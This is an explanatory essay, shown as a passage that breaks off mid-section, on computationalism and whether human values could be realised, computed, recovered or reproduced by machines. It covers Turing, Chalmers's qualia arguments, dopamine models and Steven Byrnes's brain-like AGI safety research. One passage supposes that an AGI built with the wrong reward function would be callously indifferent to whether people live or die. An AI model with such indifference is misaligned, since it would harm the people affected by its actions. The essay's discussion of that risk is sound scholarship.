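# Computationalism and whether human values can be captured by computation

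## What "computation", "value" and "captured" mean here

Computationalism is the view, in philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that minds are computations or that computations fully explain them. People often pair it with a second claim, that human values are also a matter of computation, so that someone could write them into a program, work them out from data or reproduce them in a machine. The second claim does not automatically follow from the first, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

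Suppose a retired nurse named Marta cares about her two sons, the river behind her town that she has spent years helping to clean, and not dying the way some of her patients did. Could a computer program contain what she cares about? This is actually four questions, and using a separate word for each keeps them distinct.

- Are her values *realised*? Does the computation that her brain performs fix what she values, so that nothing else about her could make a difference while the computation stayed the same?
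- Are they *computable*? Does some program exist that gives the verdicts she would give, on every choice that anyone might put to her?
- Are they *recoverable*? Could somebody work them out from data, such as her choices, her conversation and scans of her brain?
- Are they *reproducible*? Would a machine running the right program hold these values itself, and care about the river, or would it only print that Marta does?

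The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. Suppose that the chemistry of Marta's neurons matters to what she values, beyond any computation they perform. Then computation alone does not realise her values, but a program could still match her verdicts. Such a program always exists for a finite set of choices, because it can just list her answer to each one. Computability is therefore the easiest of the four to satisfy, and it becomes a serious claim only when there are infinitely many choices or the program has to be much shorter than the list. Recovering her values also differs from reproducing them. A biographer with enough letters and interviews might learn what Marta values without sharing any of it. If a future laboratory copied her brain into a machine neuron by neuron, and the copy cared about the river, the laboratory would have reproduced her values without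 anyone learning what they are.

### Computation

A computation is a process that changes one state into another by a rule we can state without saying what the states are made of. The simplest model is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states, a list of possible inputs, and a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. For example, a ticket machine that charges three coins per ticket needs three states.

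| Current state | A coin goes in | Someone presses "cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| A (nothing paid) | go to B | stay in A |
| B (one coin paid) | go to C | return one coin, go to A |
| C (two coins paid) | issue a ticket, go to A | return two coins, go to A |

The words in brackets are only a convenience, since the table defines B without them. B is the state that a coin changes to C and "cancel" changes to A, returning one coin. Brass levers, a microchip or a clerk with a good memory could carry out this table. The relation between the abstract table and a physical system that carries it out is called *implementation*.

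A finite automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot check, for records of any length, whether the number of sales equals the number of refunds. The running difference can outgrow any fixed number of states. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine without this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a Turing machine as having a finite table, of the same general kind as a finite automaton's, and an endless tape of cells. At each step it can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right, depending only on the symbol in the present cell and the machine's current state. To compare sales with refunds, the machine crosses off one sale, moves along the tape until it finds a refund to cross off, comes back, and repeats until one kind runs out. Turing also proved that a single machine,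 the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a coded copy of the other's table. A personal computer can also imitate any Turing machine until its memory is full.

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that a Turing machine can compute any mathematical function whose values can be obtained by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method to be effective. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. It must produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. And it must require no insight or ingenuity from that person. In 1936 a "computer" was a human being who did this kind of work for a living,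 and the thesis is only about what such a person can calculate by following a rule.

The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is good. Church's definitions of calculability looked nothing like Turing's, yet they all pick out the same set of functions. But the thesis has no bearing on what brains do, or even on what machines in general can do. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* makes this point against several well-known philosophers of mind.

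Some functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine. We can number all the possible programs, but there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so some real numbers have digits that no program generates. Calling something computable is therefore a claim that could be false, although nobody has yet shown that it is false of a person's verdicts.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. His example was a cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles. Together, these rules define addition. The middle level is how the device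 computes, which includes a way of writing numbers and a procedure for working on them, such as writing them in decimal digits and adding from the right while carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may use the same procedure as the register's transistors, while a register that works in binary computes the same sums by a different procedure.

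The levels show how much the four questions can differ in Marta's case. A program that matches all her verdicts agrees with her at the top level, which is enough to make her values computable. Whether it would also hold her values may depend on whether it reaches those verdicts the way she does, or even on what carries out the steps. The question of *grain* is how detailed a description of the brain one has to match to keep what matters, whether that description is of behaviour, the algorithm, neurons, chemistry or the body.

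### Three doctrines that come apart

Physicalism is the view that everything about a mind depends on physical facts, so two people could not differ mentally without differing physically. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, meaning its causes, its effects and its links to other states. State B of the ticket machine is defined in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism includes desires, along with thoughts and pains, among the states the view covers, so functionalism applies to at least some of what people mean by values. Computationalism adds that the mental processes involved are computations.

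One can hold each of these views without holding the next. Type-identity theorists are physicalists but not functionalists. They say that pain is identical to a certain kind of brain state, so a creature without such a brain feels no pain, whatever role its inner states play. A functionalist might reject computationalism because the causes and effects that make up hunger run through hormones and the gut in ways that no computational rule describes. Piccinini (2009) points out in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* that functionalism leads to computationalism only with the extra premise that all functional states are computational, which he does not find especially plausible.

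The reverse inferences also fail. A functionalist need not be a physicalist. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who brought functionalism into this debate, remarked that a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could have the functional organisation he had in mind. A computationalist need not be a functionalist either. Piccinini defines computationalism as only the claim that computations in the brain causally explain intelligent behaviour, and someone can accept that while thinking that there is more to a pain or a belief than its place in the computation.

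The stronger doctrine, computational functionalism, holds that mental states are entirely computational, including conscious experience. Piccinini judged in 2009 that it was not very popular, mostly because of worries about consciousness.

Computationalists also disagree about how much of the mind their theory covers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* mentions theorists who think cognition is computation but emotional processes are not. Someone with that view could say that computation explains how Marta plans a river clean-up but not why she cares about the river. Their theory would then leave out much of what matters to a question about values.

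### From McCulloch and Pitts to Fodor

Turing defined computation precisely, but Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the theory that the brain computes. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not. If we treat a firing neuron as a true proposition and a silent one as false, a neuron that fires only when two others both fire works as the logical "and". They argued that logic of this kind can describe the behaviour of every network of such neurons, and that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, there is a network that behaves as the expression describes. Real neurons are more complicated, but computationalism began as a theory of the brain with neurological evidence behind it. This is easy to forget because, for some decades afterwards, many of its supporters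 thought that the details of the brain had little to do with it.

*Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (Piccinini, 2004) traces how Putnam came to the idea in stages. In 1958 Putnam and Paul Oppenheim suggested that the brain might be a Turing machine with neurons for parts. Two years later Putnam compared mental states to the states in a machine table, but only to argue that the mind-body problem was a verbal confusion. He denied that human mental states form a closed enough system for such a table to describe them. In a 1962 lecture he changed his mind and said that to know what a person believes or prefers is to know something about that person's functional organisation. But he added that this organisation might be "quite different and more complicated" than a Turing machine's, so the first version of functionalism did not include computationalism.

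The two came together in a 1967 paper, *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), which proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism and described the organism's organisation as a probabilistic automaton. This resembles the ticket machine, except that its inputs come from sense organs, its outputs go to the muscles, and its table gives probabilities for what happens next. The organism is in pain when it receives certain inputs, typically from organs that signal damage. Putnam added that the table would probably have to include something like a "preference function" that ranks those inputs very low, and some ability to learn from experience. Something like valuing was therefore part of the computational theory of mind almost from the start, though the paper says little about what a preference function is.

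Jerry Fodor, Putnam's student, gave an account of psychology that fitted this picture. He used the example of explaining a car engine. We first work out that something must lift the valves to let in fuel, then find the part that does it, which is a camshaft in some engines and something else in others. On this account, psychologists begin with the functions and leave the parts to physiologists. Piccinini thinks this is where many philosophers slid from "psychologists describe functions" to "psychologists describe computations", and Fodor later conceded that he and others had conflated the two doctrines.

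Fodor also criticized Putnam's version, arguing with Ned Block in 1972 that a fixed list of machine states cannot be matched one to one with the endless variety of thoughts a person can have. Such a list also doesn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. From 1975 on, Fodor's solution was a language of thought, in which the mind stores sentence-like symbols with parts, and thinking is computation over those symbols. He called this combination "the only game in town". During the 1980s, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks disagreed with him, mostly about what kind of computation the brain performs. Many of them rejected the sentence-like symbols but still held that thinking is computation.

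### Five things called values

When people ask whether a program could capture human values, they may mean any of at least five things by "values", and Marta has or has views about each of them.

A woman has a momentary want when she craves a cigarette at four in the afternoon and no longer wants it by five. She also has stable preferences, which last for years and hold in very different circumstances. For example, she puts her sons' welfare above her own comfort and would rather have a clean river than a new car.

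Past experience has also shaped learned evaluations in her brain, which estimate how good or bad a situation is likely to be. For example, the smell of a hospital corridor puts her off before she has thought about it. She can't observe these estimates directly and might not recognise a list of them as hers.

Marta's considered ideals are what she would value if she knew more, reflected more and resolved her inconsistencies. She might give up smoking without regret, or decide that too many of the hours she spent at the river were owed to her sons. Finally, there may be moral truths. If it is a moral truth that cruelty to animals is wrong, it is wrong even if Marta has never minded it.

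The answers to the four questions depend on which of these is meant. A momentary want is fairly easy to recover, since one can usually ask the person. Learned evaluations are the most natural candidates for values that the brain's computation realises, because they are already features of the brain, but they are hard to read off. Considered ideals are the result of a process that Marta has not gone through, and her present brain determines them only if that process would lead to the same ideals whatever order she met the arguments in. Moral truths, if they exist, are not in Marta, so a perfect scan of her brain would recover her moral opinions but would not show whether they are correct.

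So an argument about one of the five seldom applies to another. Showing that learned evaluations are computations doesn't show anything about ideals, and scepticism about moral truths is no reason to doubt that a program could match Marta's preferences.

### Why researchers on brain-like AGI meet these questions

The question is practical for researchers who study brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the main learning and decision principles of the human brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he has kept revising into 2026, Steven Byrnes tries to work out how people could use such a system safely, which he regards as an unsolved technical problem.

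Byrnes holds that the brain runs some not-yet-invented variant of model-based reinforcement learning. It learns a model of the world, uses the model to plan, and learns from a reward signal which plans are worth making. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this signal. Under this rule, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. The *value function* is the learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, and it corresponds to the learned evaluations above. Byrnes places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the core of what he calls the steering subsystem. The cortex is part of the learning subsystem. He argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the reward function.

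Programmers who built an AGI on this plan would have to put some reward function into its source code. With the wrong one, Byrnes expects the system to end up callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and nobody yet knows what the right one would be. All four questions arise here. If human desires arise as Byrnes describes, that is a reason to think the brain's computation realises them. Writing people's values directly into the reward function would require those values to be computable, since anything in source code is a program. A programmer who wants the machine itself to care about people needs caring to be reproducible, and one who also wants it to act on what people would endorse after reflection needs their ideals to be recoverable. Copying the human reward function into the machine would not by itself determine its values, since roughly the same innate drives produced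 both Marta and the people who used to dump waste in her river.

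## The case that minds are computations

A programmer who wants a machine to care about people has to suppose that a machine can have a mind. One of the most careful arguments that the right program would be enough is the philosopher David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), which he wrote in 1993 and published almost unchanged two decades later. He defends two theses. *Computational sufficiency* holds that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind and many particular mental properties. *Computational explanation* holds that computation provides a general framework for explaining thought and behaviour.

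Piccinini defines computationalism as the view that computations in the brain causally explain intelligent behaviour. This comes close to the thesis of computational explanation alone. The sufficiency thesis is bolder, because it implies that a computer running the right program would think.

### Why thinking might differ from digestion

Chalmers's argument for sufficiency has two premises and a conclusion.

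1. A computation specifies a pattern of causal organisation, meaning which parts of a system affect which others, and how.
2. Mental properties depend only on a pattern of this kind.
3. So any system that carries out the right computation has the mental properties that go with it.

Premise 1 follows from Chalmers's account of implementation, in which a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure matches the computation's formal structure. The ticket machine's state B was a single label, but Chalmers describes a brain's state as a long list with an entry for each part, perhaps for each neuron. His rules give each entry's next value from the whole list and the current inputs. Two systems that fit the same list and rules have the same *causal topology*, which means their parts interact in the same pattern, whatever the parts are made of.

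Premise 2 is the surprising one, since most properties of an object are lost when its materials change and only the pattern is kept. If engineers gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal ones, preserving all the causes and effects among them, at some point the stomach would stop breaking down food and extracting energy, so it would no longer be digesting. Chalmers grants that a stomach carries out computations, because every physical system carries out some. But his desktop workstation could carry out the same ones without digesting anything, so digestion must depend on something else. He claims that thinking, by contrast, is thinking because of the computation involved. He calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves causal topology.

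He uses the same contrast to answer the objection that a simulated hurricane doesn't blow anyone's roof off. Wind is part of what a hurricane is, but whether neurons are part of what thinking is remains in dispute, so the comparison with hurricanes can't settle the question.

Chalmers argues that mental properties are organisational invariants. Following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, he holds that a belief is the belief it is because of its causal connections. Marta's belief that the river is rising, for example, came from a look at the water and a weather forecast, and it makes her phone the other volunteers and move her car. A copy of Marta with the same causal topology would have a state with all the same connections, so it would have the belief. Chalmers thinks this is also true of learning, perception and everything else that concerns what a mind does.

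He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on a person's surroundings, because computation can reproduce only what the brain contributes. The copy would not *know* that the river is rising if it were in a town where the river is falling.

This argument is strong for beliefs and similar mental states, but mostly because it assumes functionalism. A type-identity theorist, who thinks that a mental state is a kind of brain state, would reject Chalmers's account of belief and so would not reach the conclusion.

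### Whether a program could match a brain

The argument also requires that a program be able to match the brain's organisation. Chalmers thinks one can, because the known laws of physics appear to be computable. If they are, a computer can simulate what goes on in each neuron, and therefore in a network of them.

Neurons may work with continuous quantities, though, and a digital program has to round these off. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error can grow until the simulation and the brain do different things. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so normal thinking cannot depend on such small differences. The simulation would still do something the brain could have done if the noise had been slightly different, even though it might not do what the brain would have done on a particular occasion.

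In a related objection, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that brains, like weather and economies, are complex systems that no computational model can capture accurately enough to emulate, and that brains are therefore not computers. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, replies that this confuses two kinds of emulation. Perhaps no model could predict a particular brain's exact future, but computationalism requires only that a program could produce a working mind of the same type.

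Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope in a world full of such systems, and that they could not do so by computing models of them. Simon thinks this overrates people's abilities. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, and if coping requires less than accurate forecasting, rough computations may be enough.

Chalmers defends a position he calls minimal computationalism, which is much weaker than many critics suppose. It does not require the brain to be a Turing machine, follow explicit rules or manipulate sentence-like symbols, and he suspects that the stronger theories that do are all false. Minimal computationalism would be false if thought depended on uncomputable physics or infinitely precise quantities, or if it took place in a non-physical substance whose workings no program could match.

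### Replacing neurons one at a time

Conscious experience is harder to fit into this picture. Chalmers does not think that a causal role defines what it is like to see red or to have a headache, so he needs a separate argument for these felt qualities, or *qualia*. He gives it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), partly in answer to Ned Block. Block imagined the population of China organised so that people affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain. It seems bizarre that this crowd as a whole would have a headache. According to the *absent qualia* objection, if it would not, then something can have a brain's organisation and no experience at all.

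Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, yet they do. Intuition is a poor guide here for either side. So he supposes that absent qualia can occur and works out what would happen if someone turned a conscious person into an unconscious duplicate in small steps.

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him, fans shouting and his head throbbing. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. They replace the neuron next to it, then larger groups, until no neurons remain. The resulting system, called Robot, behaves exactly as he would and has the same causal organisation, but by assumption it experiences nothing.

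Chalmers finds it very implausible that the patient's experience vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron, because no known fundamental law contains a jump of that kind. If it had vanished that way, the surgeons could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that one neuron for its chip and back again.

Otherwise the experience faded. Chalmers calls one of the intermediate systems Joe. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, and feels a mild twinge where Chalmers had a throbbing headache. But Joe's parts interact just as Chalmers's did, so Joe still exclaims over the vivid uniforms and complains about his headache. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case Robot has them too.

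John Searle, a philosopher who rejects computationalism, suggested that someone in Joe's position might want to cry out that he was going blind but be unable to, and instead hear his own voice describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in him could constitute that wish. Joe's remaining neurons work as they always did, and nobody thinks the chips have developed wishes of their own.

Joe's case does not rule out a duplicate that sees blue whenever Chalmers sees red, since a series of systems could pass from red to blue without any of them being badly wrong about itself. To address this possibility, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Ten steps that are each too small to notice cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so some pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although nine-tenths of their parts are the same. He then imagines installing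 the silicon version of the remaining tenth in his own head, next to the neurons it copies, with a switch that selects which one is in use.

Each flip of the switch changes how the apple on his desk looks to him, from red to blue or back again. He notices nothing, because the rest of his brain carries on as it would have without the flip. He cannot react to the change, or even think that something odd has happened. Chalmers regards this as close to absurd, and concludes that experience depends only on functional organisation. The conclusion also covers Block's crowd, because the surgeons could replace the neurons with people carrying radios rather than with chips.

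All of this depends on the premise that "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change", at least if one is rational and paying attention. Chalmers says that denying this premise would separate experience from thought more than we have reason to expect, though he doesn't claim that the denial is contradictory. Some blind people insist that they can see, but he sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. He adds that anyone who rejects the premise has to worry that everyone's experiences of colour are already changing without our noticing, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time.

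The premise is less secure than Chalmers suggests. Our evidence for it comes from ordinary life, where experience changes along with the brain's processing. The switch keeps that processing fixed, so ordinary life is a poor guide to what would happen. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the signals that reach the front of the brain stay exactly the same.

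Carrying out the experiment would not help much either. Chalmers predicts that he would report a constant shade of red, and thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But someone who believes in dancing qualia predicts the same report.

The argument may also prove more than Chalmers wants. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing the visual cortex with a gigantic set of spreadsheets that looks up the right output for every possible input. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so again nobody notices a change. Pelczar concludes that experience depends only on a brain's inputs and outputs, not on the wiring between them.

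Chalmers, by contrast, allows that a giant lookup table might behave like a person and have no mind. He could answer that Pelczar's version needs the extra premise that a person's beliefs also depend only on inputs and outputs. Pelczar argues for that premise separately, and a defender of Chalmers can reject it. Still, the principle about noticing changes doesn't by itself determine what level of functional detail matters.

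### Dopamine and prediction errors

Computational models can also predict what neurons do. The best-known one concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys as they learned that a signal, such as a light, came before a squirt of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

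Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern from a learning algorithm that computer scientists had developed for machines. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward is on the way, and corrects it using a prediction error:

δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is any reward that just arrived, V(before) is the reward the learner expected a moment ago, and V(after) is the reward it expects from now on. The full version also discounts rewards further in the future.

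Suppose the juice is worth 10, the light comes without warning, and after each trial the learner adjusts its estimate for the light by half the error at the juice.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | New estimate for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, as the bursts of firing did in the monkeys. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error when the juice was due is −8.75, which corresponds to the drop in firing.

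Fitting an equation is not enough to show that something computes, since planets fit equations too and nobody thinks they compute their orbits. The brain, however, appears to use the dopamine signal for learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue that rats normally ignore as redundant, as if the reward had surprised them.

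Researchers still dispute how much of dopamine's activity the formula explains. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its likely cause. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues tested this idea by giving mice extra rewards, either with a cue of their own or without one. The dopamine response to the original cue shrank only when the extra rewards came without a cue. A prediction-error model could explain this result if it suitably represented the time between trials, but Jeong's model could not. In the same year, however, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain tracked how unexpected a movement was, regardless of any reward, so dopamine signals more than reward prediction errors.

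The competing accounts are all computational, so they disagree only about which computation the neurons perform. This supports computational explanation as a method in neuroscience, but it also means that these experiments test particular models much more than the general thesis. The experiments don't support sufficiency either, because a spreadsheet can calculate every row of the table above, and few people would say that it wanted the juice.

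### The brain as an information-processing mechanism

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski defends a claim that is roughly as strong as such evidence supports. He holds that the brain is a specific kind of information-processing mechanism, and that processing information is necessary for cognition even if it isn't sufficient. He uses "information" broadly, so that anything that can be in more than one state can carry it. A mechanism processes information when those states change other states as some model of computation describes.

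He argues that most objections attack claims computationalists do not have to make. A logic gate computes without containing anything like software, so the brain could too. Critics have pointed out that people can draw a banknote only crudely from memory, and concluded that the brain doesn't store representations as computers do. But computers also store representations that leave out detail, such as compressed photographs.

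In 2017, the only objection he found at all plausible at first sight was that common sense might be impossible or extremely hard to build into a machine. He already doubted it, partly because he had worked as a technical translator when translators laughed at machine translation, and had since seen them come to depend on it.

He also concedes that computation may not be enough to give a symbol meaning, and that theories of meaning usually add something else, such as the function a state serves. Chalmers, who also defends the computational view, expects the right causal organisation to provide the brain's contribution to meaning, so the two disagree about how much of a mind computation accounts for.

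### What follows for thought and for experience

There is a good case that cognition is computation. If remembering, planning and believing consist in what certain states do, and a program can reproduce the relevant causes and effects, then a machine running that program remembers, plans and believes, leaving aside what the environment contributes. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say what else believing involves, or find something in the brain's workings that no program can reproduce.

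For experience, the case depends on the premise about noticing, and much remains open even if that premise is true. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if every conscious system were made of neurons, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the like. According to the principle, two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences, but this doesn't imply that silicon, or anything else, can have that organisation. Chalmers accepts this, and needs the separate claim about computable physics to conclude that a computer could be conscious.

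In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39% of the professional philosophers who responded accepted or leaned toward consciousness in future AI systems, and 3% did so for the systems of the time, according to *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, had asked users of the prediction site Metaculus to guess the figure for future systems, and their combined estimate was higher, at about 53%. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the 3% is a poor guide to opinion about today's systems.

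The same survey asked about uploading a mind to a computer by a process that destroys the brain. Of the respondents, 54% said that the person dies and 27% said that the person survives. This is weaker evidence against computationalism than it looks, because someone can believe that the upload thinks and feels while denying that it is the same person.

Chalmers claims only that the right organisation gives rise to experience as a matter of natural law, just as mass gives rise to gravity. In a note added in 2011, he said that a system with the same organisation but no consciousness remains possible in principle, though the laws of our world rule it out. If his argument is right, a neuron-by-neuron copy of Marta would feel the cold of the river, but the argument doesn't explain why that pattern of causes should feel like anything.

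## The case that human values are computations

If a neuron-by-neuron copy of Marta would think as she does, it would presumably care about the river too. That is some reason to believe that the computation in her brain determines her values, but it doesn't show which part of the computation they are or how they got there. People who call values computations usually mean one of two more specific claims. One, about mechanism, is that a process of learning and reward, which a program could in principle describe, produces everything a person wants. The other, about meaning, is that when Marta calls something "right", the word refers to the output of a particular computation.

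The claim about the mechanism and the claim about meaning could each be true without the other. Someone who believes in moral truths could accept the whole mechanism and still think it sometimes leads people to care about those truths. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on how the brain came to perform the computation.

### From an innate drive to a plan

Byrnes gives a detailed version of the claim about mechanism. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), a post in his series, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful only through experience. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the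 hypothalamus and brainstem, and its rules come from the genome.

Byrnes compares those rules to the code in tax software that attaches a particular form whenever a file comes from California or Texas. One rule might produce goosebumps in the cold. Another might respond to undernourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. He thinks squirrels and people have vaguely similar learning algorithms but learn such different things mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. A squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward high social status, though he calls this oversimplified.

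This is harder to explain for a value such as wanting a friend to do well. The cortex learns concepts like friendship, debt and popularity during a person's life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. So the genome can't just contain a rule that rewards Marta when a friend prospers. Byrnes accepts that every such desire needs an explanation of how the steering subsystem could have got information about the desire's object.

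Suppose Marta's friend Ilse has a job interview next week, and Marta wants her to get the job. On an account like Byrnes's, this desire might have developed like this.

1. *Innate reward.* The steering subsystem has its own crude senses, separate from those of the cortex, and reacts to cues such as a scream. Perhaps it also gives a small reward when someone familiar smiles or laughs. As a child, Marta would have received this reward whenever her friends were visibly happy.
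2. *Learned evaluation.* Good news tends to come before smiles. Marta's response moves from the smile to the news, as the monkeys' dopamine response moved from the juice to the light, and after some years the mere thought of a friend's success attracts her, even if she will only hear about it in a letter.
3. *Plan.* Ilse's bus is unreliable, and Marta thinks that a lift would raise her chance of getting the job from 50% to 60%. If the learned value of Ilse's success is 20, the lift is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, and Marta offers it unless the drive would cost her more than that.

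Marta now has a goal that involves cars and appointments, although none of her innate drives do. Byrnes says that explicit goals in general result from a "complicated dance" between innate drives and learned content.

The learned evaluation has the best evidence, although extending that evidence from a flash of light to the idea of a friend's success is a large extrapolation. People plainly make plans like Marta's, but it is less clear that they choose among them by consulting a learned number. The innate reward is mostly conjecture. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the brain implements the drives behind altruism, sympathy or generosity, and that the circuits might be "a frightfully complicated mess".

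There is some indirect evidence for innate social drives. Newborn babies attend to faces, which suggests that the brainstem directs attention to them, but attending to a face is very different from being glad for the person. Byrnes also describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could explain what honour and justice require but weren't moved by either. If he is right about them, understanding ethics and caring about it are separate. But a few acquaintances are weak evidence, and they don't show where in the brain the difference would be.

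Byrnes also mentions a patient, SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. Her case supports his argument that general intelligence does not require the usual social instincts. But he puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so her case is not evidence that those emotions come from the steering subsystem.

### Objections from neuroscience

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes calls his division of the brain into two subsystems a hypothesis. It resembles the "triune brain" that Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s, in which evolution added a mammalian layer and then a rational one on top of a reptilian core. Neuroscientists have rejected MacLean's theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes agrees that it is rubbish. He thinks both of his own subsystems are extremely old, and points out that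 in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a region that learns and to one that does not.

He also notes that the telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with the parts he thinks learn from scratch, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit his view that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem, but they don't show that these regions begin with nothing useful in them, which is the more controversial claim.

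The neuroscientist David Linden cites the brain's two sets of sensory systems as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes replies that he would build an AGI the same way. A mouse needs to run from an expanding dark shape overhead the first time it sees one, and the genome can't attach that response to a detector in the visual cortex if the cortex hasn't yet learned what its neurons will detect. This is a good explanation of why an animal would need two systems, provided that the cortex learns from scratch.

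Other critics doubt that the cortex learns from scratch, because it has a great deal of innate structure. Byrnes replies that learning from scratch is compatible with innate architecture and innate learning rules. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, start with random connection strengths, but their layout directs learning towards patterns among neighbouring pixels. This answers the objection but somewhat weakens his larger claim that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, because innate wiring that can make the cortex favour some patterns might also make a person favour some outcomes.

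There is also no agreed account of how the cortex learns. O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that a sufficient theory must approximate a powerful general learning algorithm, use circuits known to exist in the brain, and explain in detail how each mechanism works. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's picture as a remarkable synthesis, and its writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes is therefore not alone in finding the general idea plausible, but agreement between two people doesn't test it.

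Byrnes disagrees about values with Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two systems. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values of its own. But he also describes "we", the model in the neocortex, as imagining a better future that the old brain might ruin. Byrnes points out that a model without goals could not hope for a better future. He argues that curiosity about the universe comes from the steering subsystem, just as hunger does, and that people locate it elsewhere only because they are prouder of it.

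### Whether the mechanism gives values authority

Byrnes argues that a reason can move someone only if it ends in something they already find motivating. If he told someone they ought to put pebbles in their ears and they asked why, he could only repeat that there are no pebbles in there and there should be. He thinks innate social drives provide the motivation for ethics. An agent without these drives might still behave well to win allies, but would not care about behaving well for its own sake.

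This is an explanation of why fairness moves Marta, and Byrnes explicitly takes no position on whether there are facts about right and wrong. The mechanism could not settle that question anyway. His list of social instincts includes jealousy and the drive for status along with sympathy and guilt. If Marta envies Ilse's new job, her envy has the same kind of origin as her wish for Ilse to get it. That origin doesn't determine which of the two she should act on, so if her sympathy has more authority than her envy, the authority must come from something else.

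### "Right" as the name of a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an answer in a series of posts in 2008, while trying to work out how to build an AI that would do what is right. *The Meaning of Right* starts from the observation that, in planning, rightness passes backwards from an outcome to whatever would bring it about. If it is right to stop a train that is about to hit a child, it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string.

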